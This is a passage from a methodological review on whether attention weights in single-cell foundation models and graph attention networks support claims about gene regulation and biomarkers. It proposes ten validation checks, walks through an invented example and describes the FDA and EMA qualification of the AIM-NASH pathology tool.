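Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones and that the relevant information is spread throughout the network. However, disabling 20 random heads lowered the AUROC by 0.007, while disabling 50 hardly changed it, so the effect seems to depend on which random heads were chosen.

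Another possible explanation is that the disabled parts come after the attention being measured. The starting value of 0.704 is the AUROC for layer 13, so the test probably measured attention there. Information in a transformer moves forward through the layers, so a change in layer 14 cannot affect attention in layer 13. Disabling all 18 heads in layer 14 changed the AUROC by exactly 0.0000. Removing the feed-forward part of layers 13 to 15, which comes after the attention step in each layer, had the same result. Removing the feed-forward part of layer 8 lowered the AUROC by 0.005.

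Attention matches TRRUST best in the later layers, so many of the "regulatory" heads probably come too late to affect the measurement, while random heads are more often in early layers. If so, the experiment is a poor test of whether Geneformer depends on the "regulatory" heads. In another of Kendiukhov's checks, giving equal attention to all genes in ten of these heads changed the final output 23 times as much as doing so in ten random heads, which suggests that the output does depend on the "regulatory" heads.

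The journal version includes a similar experiment with scGPT, which has 96 heads, but measures how well attention recovers known regulatory links. Before any heads were disabled, the AUROC was about 0.8 in cells from three tissues. Disabling the 20 heads that best match TRRUST lowered it by 0.039 in immune cells, 0.046 in kidney and 0.101 in brain. Disabling 20 random heads lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067, respectively. The "regulatory" heads therefore matter in scGPT, but apparently no more than others.

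### A response is not the same as a direct link

Suppose gene A activates gene B, and B activates gene C. Switching off A lowers the activity of both B and C, but only the link from A to B is direct. If the cell compensates for the loss of A, however, B may hardly change even though A regulates it. A method could therefore identify direct links well and still predict responses poorly.

Attention does better at identifying known links. In the first layer of Geneformer, it matched known protein interactions with an AUROC of 0.64. In layer 15, it matched the regulatory links in TRRUST with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for correlation. Controlling for the correlation between the genes in each pair removed only 3% of the TRRUST signal, so attention in these layers captures more than correlation.

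Gene-level properties explain much more of the match between attention and known links. When Kendiukhov removed the influence of each gene's activity, variance and detection from the layer 13 scores, the AUROC for TRRUST links fell from 0.66 to 0.54. In another control, Kendiukhov shuffled the known links while keeping the number of links per gene the same, and attention still matched the shuffled links with an AUROC of about 0.63. Most of the match therefore reflects which genes have many recorded links rather than which gene regulates which.

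A more specific test in the journal version measures whether each regulator's known targets rank above other genes. For nine regulators in K562 cells, the mean AUROC was 0.654 at layer 13, and all nine were above 0.5. For 54 regulators in RPE1 cells, it was only 0.559. This is modest evidence that attention can suggest direct targets, at least for some well-studied regulators.

Kendiukhov also proposes grouping cells by state before calculating the scores and reports that this improves the recovery of known links by up to 1.85 times in brain data. The supplement to the first version gives the same ratio for simulated cells. On real attention scores from brain tissue, grouping raised the AUROC by at most 0.06 and did not improve the best layer.

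Other parts of these models do not seem to contain much more causal information. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, disabled internal features of Geneformer and scGPT and compared the effects with real knockdowns. The direction of change was right 56.4% of the time, compared with about half by guessing. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that the features of both models reflect shared activity and pathways. But when researchers knocked down regulatory genes, the features responded in a way specific to the gene's known targets for only 3 of the 48 genes tested (6.2%).

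### Models designed to find regulation

Attention may work better in models built to infer gene networks from it. Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025) trained one such transformer, *scPRINT*, on more than 50 million cells. On genome-wide knockdown data, it did better than Geneformer but worse than GENIE3, an older method without attention that looks for the genes that best predict another gene's activity. It outperformed GENIE3 when Kalfon and colleagues used knockdown data to choose which attention heads to average. Some heads therefore seem to contain useful information, but finding them required knockdown data.

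*Central Dogma Transformer II* (Ota, 2026) trained a model directly on knockdowns in K562 cells, leaving out the knockdown of *GFI1B*, a gene that regulates many others. The model's attention still picked out genes in the *GFI1B* network 6.6 times as often as expected by chance. For five such genes, its predicted knockdown effects had a mean correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects.

Ota treats this accuracy as evidence that the model has learned the mechanism, but the model could make these predictions without any knowledge of regulation. It receives the activity of every gene in the cell after the knockdown and predicts how far each gene is from its average in untreated cells, so it could simply learn the averages and subtract them. The enrichment for *GFI1B* is better evidence, and comparing it with the enrichment in rankings by correlation and variance would show how much attention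 contributes.

### Testing a highly ranked gene in the laboratory

In *Graph attention network‐driven single‐cell omics analysis*, Bie, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a graph attention network (GAT) to rank genes that might explain why liver cancers become resistant to the drug sorafenib, then tested one of them in the laboratory. The GAT gave each candidate gene an "importance value", but they do not say whether these values are attention coefficients. They grouped the candidates by process, including two forms of cell death and the attachment of sugars to other molecules, so they may have chosen the genes partly because they already suspected those processes. One high-ranking gene was *B4GALNT1*, which encodes an enzyme that helps make sugar-bearing fats in the cell membrane.

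Bie and colleagues tested *B4GALNT1* carefully, raising its activity in some liver cancer cells and knocking it out in others with two different guide RNAs. The two changes had opposite effects on the membrane fats, and cells with more *B4GALNT1* were better protected against one form of cell death. Restoring the normal gene reversed the effects of the knockout better than adding a version that encodes a disabled enzyme. In 92 patients who had taken sorafenib, those with more of the protein responded less well and had poorer survival.

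These results support a role for *B4GALNT1* in resistance, but they do not test the ranking. The control cells received empty carriers or guides with no target, which shows that the effects came from *B4GALNT1*. Testing whether the GAT helped to choose this gene would require the same experiments on low-ranked candidates, because if 30% of all candidates affected resistance, a gene picked at random would have a 30% chance of doing so.

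Testing the ranking requires many genes. If 60% of high-ranking genes affected resistance and 30% of low-ranking ones did, researchers would need about 42 genes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Engineering a separate cell line for each gene would be a lot of work, but a pooled CRISPRi screen can easily cover that many. Data from such screens already exist for some cell types, including K562.

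## Checks to pass before a ranking counts as a biological finding

Ali, Kendiukhov, and Chan and colleagues have each called for stricter standards for such claims, and their proposals cover most of the checks in the table. Checks on the model come first, because a network that has learned nothing about the disease cannot produce a meaningful ranking. Checks on the ranking then remove genes that would rank high whatever the diagnosis, which leaves fewer candidates for the expensive work with new patients and new measurements. The same checks apply to brain regions and connections.

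| Check | Fails if | False finding it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make every choice inside the folds and keep relatives together | Any choice used the held-out people | Genes that rank high because of leaked information |
| 2. Retrain on shuffled diagnoses | More than 5% of shuffled runs predict as well as the real one | A ranking from a network that has learned nothing |
| 3. Retrain with equal attention weights | The network predicts as well as before | Differences in weights that the task does not need |
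| 4. Rank genes in the shuffled runs | The gene scores as high as it did with real diagnoses | Genes favoured by the data or the graph |
| 5. Compare with degree and rewired graphs | The gene scores as high on rewired graphs | Hubs presented as having a special place in the disease network |
| 6. Repeat over seeds and folds | The gene is rarely near the top | Accidents of one training run |
| 7. Apply two perturbation measures | The gene affects the model no more than similar genes do | Large weights with little influence |
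| 8. Compare with simple statistics | A plain comparison finds the same genes | Credit to the network for an ordinary difference |
| 9. Test an independent cohort | The expected difference does not appear | Peculiarities of one group of patients |
| 10. Use a different assay | The difference disappears | Artefacts of one measurement method |

### Checks on the model

Ali's study of ADHD offers a workable rule for the first check. Steps that apply a fixed rule to everyone, such as adding up the RNA variants of a gene, can run once on the whole cohort, but steps that involve a choice, such as selecting genes or drawing edges, must be rerun in each fold on the training participants alone. For doubtful steps, researchers can ask whether one person's data would change if someone else left the study. By that standard, even Ali's filter for low activity belongs inside the folds, because it kept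 genes that were active enough in at least 20% of samples. The filter ignored diagnoses, so it probably did little harm.

Choosing when to stop training also needs separate data. Researchers can set aside part of each training set to choose the settings and the stopping point, and use the held-out fold only once. Holding out a whole hospital at a time is stricter, because it tests whether the network works on data from a scanner or laboratory not represented in its training data.

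For the second check, researchers shuffle the diagnoses, retrain the network and repeat this $B$ times. If $b$ of the shuffled runs predict at least as well as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

The shuffling should break only the link with the disease. In the fNIRS study of Alzheimer's disease, it also broke the link with age. Shuffling within groups of similar age, sex and hospital avoids this. For twin pairs in which one twin is ill, researchers can swap the diagnoses within pairs, which allows $2^{16}$ = 65,536 arrangements for the 16 pairs in the ADHD study. The public ADHD data did not include each participant's sex, so Ali removed a fixed set of Y-chromosome genes, but a gene such as *XIST*, which is active mainly in females, could still have revealed a participant's sex.

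There are two ways to run the third check. A biomarker study needs the first, which is to retrain the network with equal weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with text models. This tests whether the task requires learned attention. The second is to take a network that is already trained and set its weights to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of neighbours, which tests whether that network uses the weights it learned.

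### Checks on the ranking

The second check already produces hundreds of networks trained on shuffled diagnoses, so saving their attention scores costs almost nothing. For each gene $j$, researchers can compare the real score $A_j$ with the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ of its scores in the shuffled runs:

$$z_j = \frac{A_j - \mu_j}{s_j}$$

With 300 genes, some will have a high $z_j$ by chance. To allow for this, researchers can calculate $z_j$ for every gene in every shuffled run and record the largest value from each run. The cut-off is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. The real and shuffled scores must be averages over the same number of training runs, because averaging reduces random variation.

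A gene that fails this test may still matter in the disease, but its rank is not evidence that it does, because the network would have ranked it about as high without information about who was ill.

To compare attention with degree, the researcher first correlates the attention scores with the number of connections. A stricter test uses rewired graphs. The researcher picks two edges, say A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B unless those edges already exist. Every gene keeps its number of connections. After enough swaps, almost every gene has new neighbours, and the researcher retrains the network on the rewired graph with the real diagnoses.

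If a gene scores as high on rewired graphs as on the real one, its rank comes from its degree or its own activity. It may still be a disease gene, but its rank is not evidence that its particular neighbours matter. Rewiring also breaks up clusters of genes with similar activity, so a higher score on the real graph may reflect clustering in general rather than the gene's particular neighbours.

Researchers can also rewire the list of known links used to evaluate a ranking. When Kendiukhov did this for correlations between genes in brain tissue, the AUROC fell only from 0.76 to 0.69. Almost three quarters of the apparent success (0.19 of the 0.26 above chance) therefore came from how many recorded links each regulatory gene has.

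A simple measure for the sixth check is how often a gene reaches the top 20 across repeated runs, counting near-identical genes as one group. Kendiukhov recommends also reporting a measure for the whole ranking, because the two can move in opposite directions. When the number of kidney cells rose from 200 to 1,000, the top of scGPT's attention ranking matched known regulation less well in all nine runs. But the AUROC for the whole ranking rose from 0.86 with 200 cells to 0.93 with 3,000.

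The two perturbation measures should serve different purposes. Blocking a gene's messages shows how much the output depends on that gene, while permutation importance shows whether the gene helps the network predict correctly in held-out people. Shuffling is random, so it needs repeating. Ali averaged 20 shuffles per gene in each fold. For a fair comparison, a gene should be compared with others of similar degree.

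### Checks on the biology

The simplest competing ranking comes from comparing patients with controls, adjusting for age, sex and the mix of cells in the sample. If this comparison finds the same genes, their association with the disease still holds, but the network wasn't needed to find it. To test whether attention adds anything, researchers can use the simple statistics to predict which genes will differ in a second cohort, then see whether adding the attention scores improves the predictions. Kendiukhov ran a test of this kind for gene knockdowns. Its stricter versions kept all data on a given responding gene in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a model could learn that some genes respond to almost any knockdown.

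Before looking at the independent cohort, researchers should fix the list of genes, the direction of each expected difference and the statistical test. A second cohort is necessary even for rankings based on simple statistics. When Ali ranked genes by ordinary tests in all 76 participants and again in the 44 of them who were not twins, the two top-20 lists shared only two genes.

A suitable cohort may not exist. Ali found no comparable public whole-blood dataset for ADHD, only a larger one that covers some types of blood cell. Without a suitable cohort, the ranking remains untested, which is different from having failed.

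The last check is to measure the same gene or brain region by another method. Sequencing results can depend on the amount of RNA in a sample or the day it was processed, so a targeted test of one gene's RNA, or an antibody test of its protein, can expose an artefact. For a brain region, this might mean using a different scanner or type of scan. Even if a result holds up in a new cohort and a new assay, showing that the gene causes the disease would take an intervention.

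### An invented ranking worked through

Suppose a study measures 300 genes in the blood of 200 patients and 200 controls of the same age and sex. Its GAT has an AUROC of 0.81, which falls to 0.72 when the researchers select genes and decide when to stop training using only the training data. In 200 shuffled runs, the mean AUROC is 0.50 and the highest is 0.58, so p is about 0.005. The same network with equal attention weights reaches 0.68. The difference of 0.04 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.07, so the model passes this check too.

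The researchers score each gene by the total attention it receives, averaged over heads, people and folds. The average over all genes is exactly 1. These are the top five genes:

| Gene | Connections | Score | Mean with shuffled diagnoses (SD) | $z$ | Mean on rewired graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 62 | 3.30 | 3.21 (0.15) | 0.6 | 3.25 |
| Q | 48 | 2.90 | 2.30 (0.12) | 5.0 | 2.86 |
| R | 30 | 2.60 | 2.52 (0.16) | 0.5 | 2.55 |
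| S | 25 | 2.40 | 1.30 (0.20) | 5.5 | 1.40 |
| T | 21 | 2.20 | 1.45 (0.15) | 5.0 | 1.60 |

The cut-off for $z$ is 3.6, and only eight of the top 20 genes exceed it. The top-ranked gene, P, fails because it is a hub that gets nearly the same score when diagnoses are assigned at random. R has half as many connections but also fails, perhaps because its activity varies widely for reasons unrelated to the disease. Q passes, but it scores almost as high on rewired graphs, so the study's results don't support any claim about its connections.

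Four of the eight genes reach the top 20 in fewer than half of 50 repeated runs. One of these four, T, has almost the same activity as another gene, U. At least one of the two reaches the top 20 in 45 runs, so the researchers keep them as a pair. That leaves five candidates, counting the pair as one.

Three of the five fail the perturbation tests. Shuffling S lowers the AUROC by only 0.001, and blocking its messages changes the output no more than blocking those of other genes with about 25 connections. S has large weights but sends small messages. Shuffling Q lowers the AUROC by 0.020, and shuffling T and U together lowers it by 0.015. If the researchers had shuffled only T, the network could have used U instead, and the pair might have seemed unimportant.

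A plain comparison of patients and controls ranks Q fourth, while T and U are in the middle of the list. In a new cohort of 250 patients and 250 controls, Q is more active in patients by 0.34 standard deviations (p = 0.0001). A different RNA test on 400 of these samples gives a difference of 0.31. The average of T and U differs by only 0.06 (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.24). The pair may be a suppressor variable, like age in the earlier blood-pressure example.

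Of the 20 genes, only Q is left. The researchers can report that Q is more active in patients' blood, although an ordinary comparison would have found this difference without the network.

This finding is still far from a diagnostic test. If Q's activity follows a normal distribution with equal spread in both groups, reversing the formula that Ali used for the standardised difference gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.34}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.60$$

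A cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people would detect only about 17% of patients.

### From a finding to a qualified biomarker

In the United States, a biomarker developer can ask the FDA to qualify a biomarker for use in drug trials. Drug companies can then rely on it for that purpose without justifying it again for each drug. The developer submits a letter of intent, then a qualification plan, then a full qualification package, and the FDA reviews each one.

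The checks depend on the context of use, which the FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI) Outline of suggested Content Elements* (2026) defines as the circumstances in which the biomarker is to be used in drug development and regulatory review. Each submission may include only one context of use, stated in at most 500 characters, that names the biomarker category, the purpose, the target population and the type of study. The developer must also supply a decision tree with any cut-offs. Contexts that concern only the treatment of individual patients are outside the qualification programme.

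For gene Q, the context might be "diagnostic biomarker to select people for phase 2 trials". An AUROC of 0.60 could hardly support that use. A list of 20 genes could not even fit that form, because it has no measured value to apply a cut-off to.

The next check, analytical validation, tests whether the measurement is accurate and repeatable. The outline has fields for units, detection limits, sample handling and quality control, and for imaging biomarkers also the software's name and version. If the biomarker combines several measurements, the developer must list every component and explain the weighting. In reply to one proposal about liver disease, the FDA also asked the developer to describe the gaps in knowledge and how it would address them.

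Clinical validation tests whether the value is a suitable measure for its context of use in the intended population. Accuracy alone is not enough to establish this. Pakravan (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning*, trained a GAT to identify cocaine use disorder using brain scans from 138 people. The model was right 80% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and it assigned up to 95% confidence to some wrong diagnoses. A trial that used such confidence values to select participants would enroll some people who had been misdiagnosed.

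A valid measurement must also lead to better decisions than existing methods do. For example, doctors usually detect liver injury from enzymes called transaminases, but damaged muscle releases these too. Glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH) helps identify liver injury caused by a drug in trial participants whose transaminases are high because of muscle damage. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) qualified GLDH as a safety biomarker for use alongside the standard markers, almost two years after the agency received the full qualification package. It states that researchers have not studied GLDH in people with existing liver disease.

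The outline also states that a biomarker's name does not include the detection method or algorithm. For example, the biomarker is "Total Kidney Volume" whichever program traces the kidney on the scan. Most attention-derived rankings, such as the autism list with Vermis 6 at the top, do not specify a quantity like this.

### What regulators validated in AIM-NASH

Regulators have nonetheless qualified a measurement that comes from a graph neural network. AIM-NASH, made by PathAI, scores liver biopsies in trials for MASH (formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. Pathologists grade four features: fat, inflammation, swollen or "ballooned" cells, and scarring (fibrosis). They often disagree, so trials usually need several readers.

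According to the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), the tool first labels each pixel of the scanned biopsy with image-recognition networks trained on 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists. Graph networks then turn the spatial pattern of these labels into the four scores. PathAI trained the graph networks on scores from ten pathologists. During training, the networks also estimated each pathologist's bias, which the finished tool leaves out.

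PathAI then locked the model and tested its scores. To measure repeatability, technicians scanned about 150 cases on three days with the same scanner. To measure reproducibility, three sites scanned the same cases. In the clinical validation, pathologists scored 1,501 cases with the tool, and PathAI compared their scores with those of an expert panel. The last two columns show weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

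| Feature | Same scores on different days | Same scores at different sites | Same scores from two pathologists | Kappa with the tool | Kappa without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 93% | 86% | 70% | 0.677 | 0.674 |
| Inflammation | 96% | 85% | 45% | 0.419 | 0.297 |
| Ballooning | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.563 | 0.414 |
| Fibrosis | 93% | 87% | 62% | 0.653 | 0.645 |

The tool clearly improved agreement with the panel for inflammation and ballooning, and made almost no difference for fat and fibrosis. PathAI had aimed to show that agreement between sites was above 85%, but only ballooning met this target with statistical confidence. The comparison was with other pathologists, so it shows that the scores match expert opinion, but not that they predict which patients will become seriously ill.

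PathAI ran the locked model five times and got identical scores, so the variation in the table comes from scanning the slides. Retraining a GAT for each analysis adds another source of variation.

AIM-NASH also provides something like an explanation, in the form of coloured overlays that show the pathologist where the software has found fat, inflammation, ballooning or fibrosis. PathAI validated the overlays separately by having three pathologists judge 160 image sections per feature, and required the lower confidence limit of the success rate to exceed 85%. For finding ballooned cells, the rate was 87% and the lower limit 83%, so the European Medicines Agency concluded that the study had formally failed. It accepted the overlays anyway, because they are only an aid and a pathologist reviews every case. By this standard, a map of attention weights would also need separate validation, even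 if the model classifies accurately.

The qualification covers only the locked version of the tool, used on slides from one scanner model by a single central pathologist, who can reject the scores. Major changes, such as adding a relevant amount of new training data, might require a new qualification. All the validation data came from the United States, and the agency recommended including pathologists from other regions in any later studies.

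The claim also narrowed. PathAI's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)*, submitted to the FDA in April 2020, proposed the scores as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for a patient's actual outcome in a trial. In December 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified the tool to help pathologists, who remain fully responsible for the final interpretation, assess disease activity.

A score calculated from attention coefficients could qualify as a biomarker, but researchers would first have to lock the network, define one value per patient and validate that value for a stated use. This would validate only the score, so the genes or regions with the largest coefficients would still need their own evidence.

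### Objections to strict checks

One objection is that small studies will miss real effects. If a disease gene has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it will pass all five only 33% of the time. Many psychiatric studies have fewer than 100 participants, and researchers cannot easily recruit more.

A cohort the size of Ali's has a problem even before these checks, because a gene like Q would reach p < 0.05 in a plain comparison only about 32% of the time. If the researchers tested 300 genes and corrected for multiple testing, the chance would fall to about 1%. Looser standards would let in the few real genes along with many more false positives. A small cohort is more useful for testing two or three genes that another study has already identified.

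Small studies can also report what they could not rule out. The interval for T and U, for example, does not rule out a modest difference. As another remedy, Ali suggests recruiting people with one subtype of ADHD. The biological effects of different subtypes may partly cancel out in a mixed group, so a smaller but more uniform cohort could reveal more.

The procedure tests whether changing a particular gene affects the model more than changing similar genes does, which researchers can measure directly. It does not require two complete rankings to agree. That requirement may seem unfair to attention, because other attribution methods also disagree with one another, as they did on the breast tumours that Higgins and colleagues studied. Researchers should apply the same checks to a SHAP ranking, except the one with equal attention weights.

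The most practical objection is that a ranking can be useful without being a finding. Laboratories have to choose which genes to study, and producing an attention ranking takes almost no extra work once the network exists. Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From GWAS Signals to Molecular Mechanisms*, similarly see the role of explainable AI in genetics as producing hypotheses that laboratories can test. They also give a reason to do those tests. Variants at or near the gene *FTO* were statistically linked to a trait, but experiments showed that the variants act on other, distant genes.

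Using a ranking to choose which genes to test requires less evidence, but the ranking still needs to be compared with other ways of choosing. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 genes and 10% of all candidates are real. Choosing at random would find about five. If 20% of the genes at the top of the attention ranking are real, testing those would find about ten, which is a worthwhile gain. But if 25% of the genes chosen by a plain comparison of patients and controls are real, the laboratory would find 12 or 13 without training a network.
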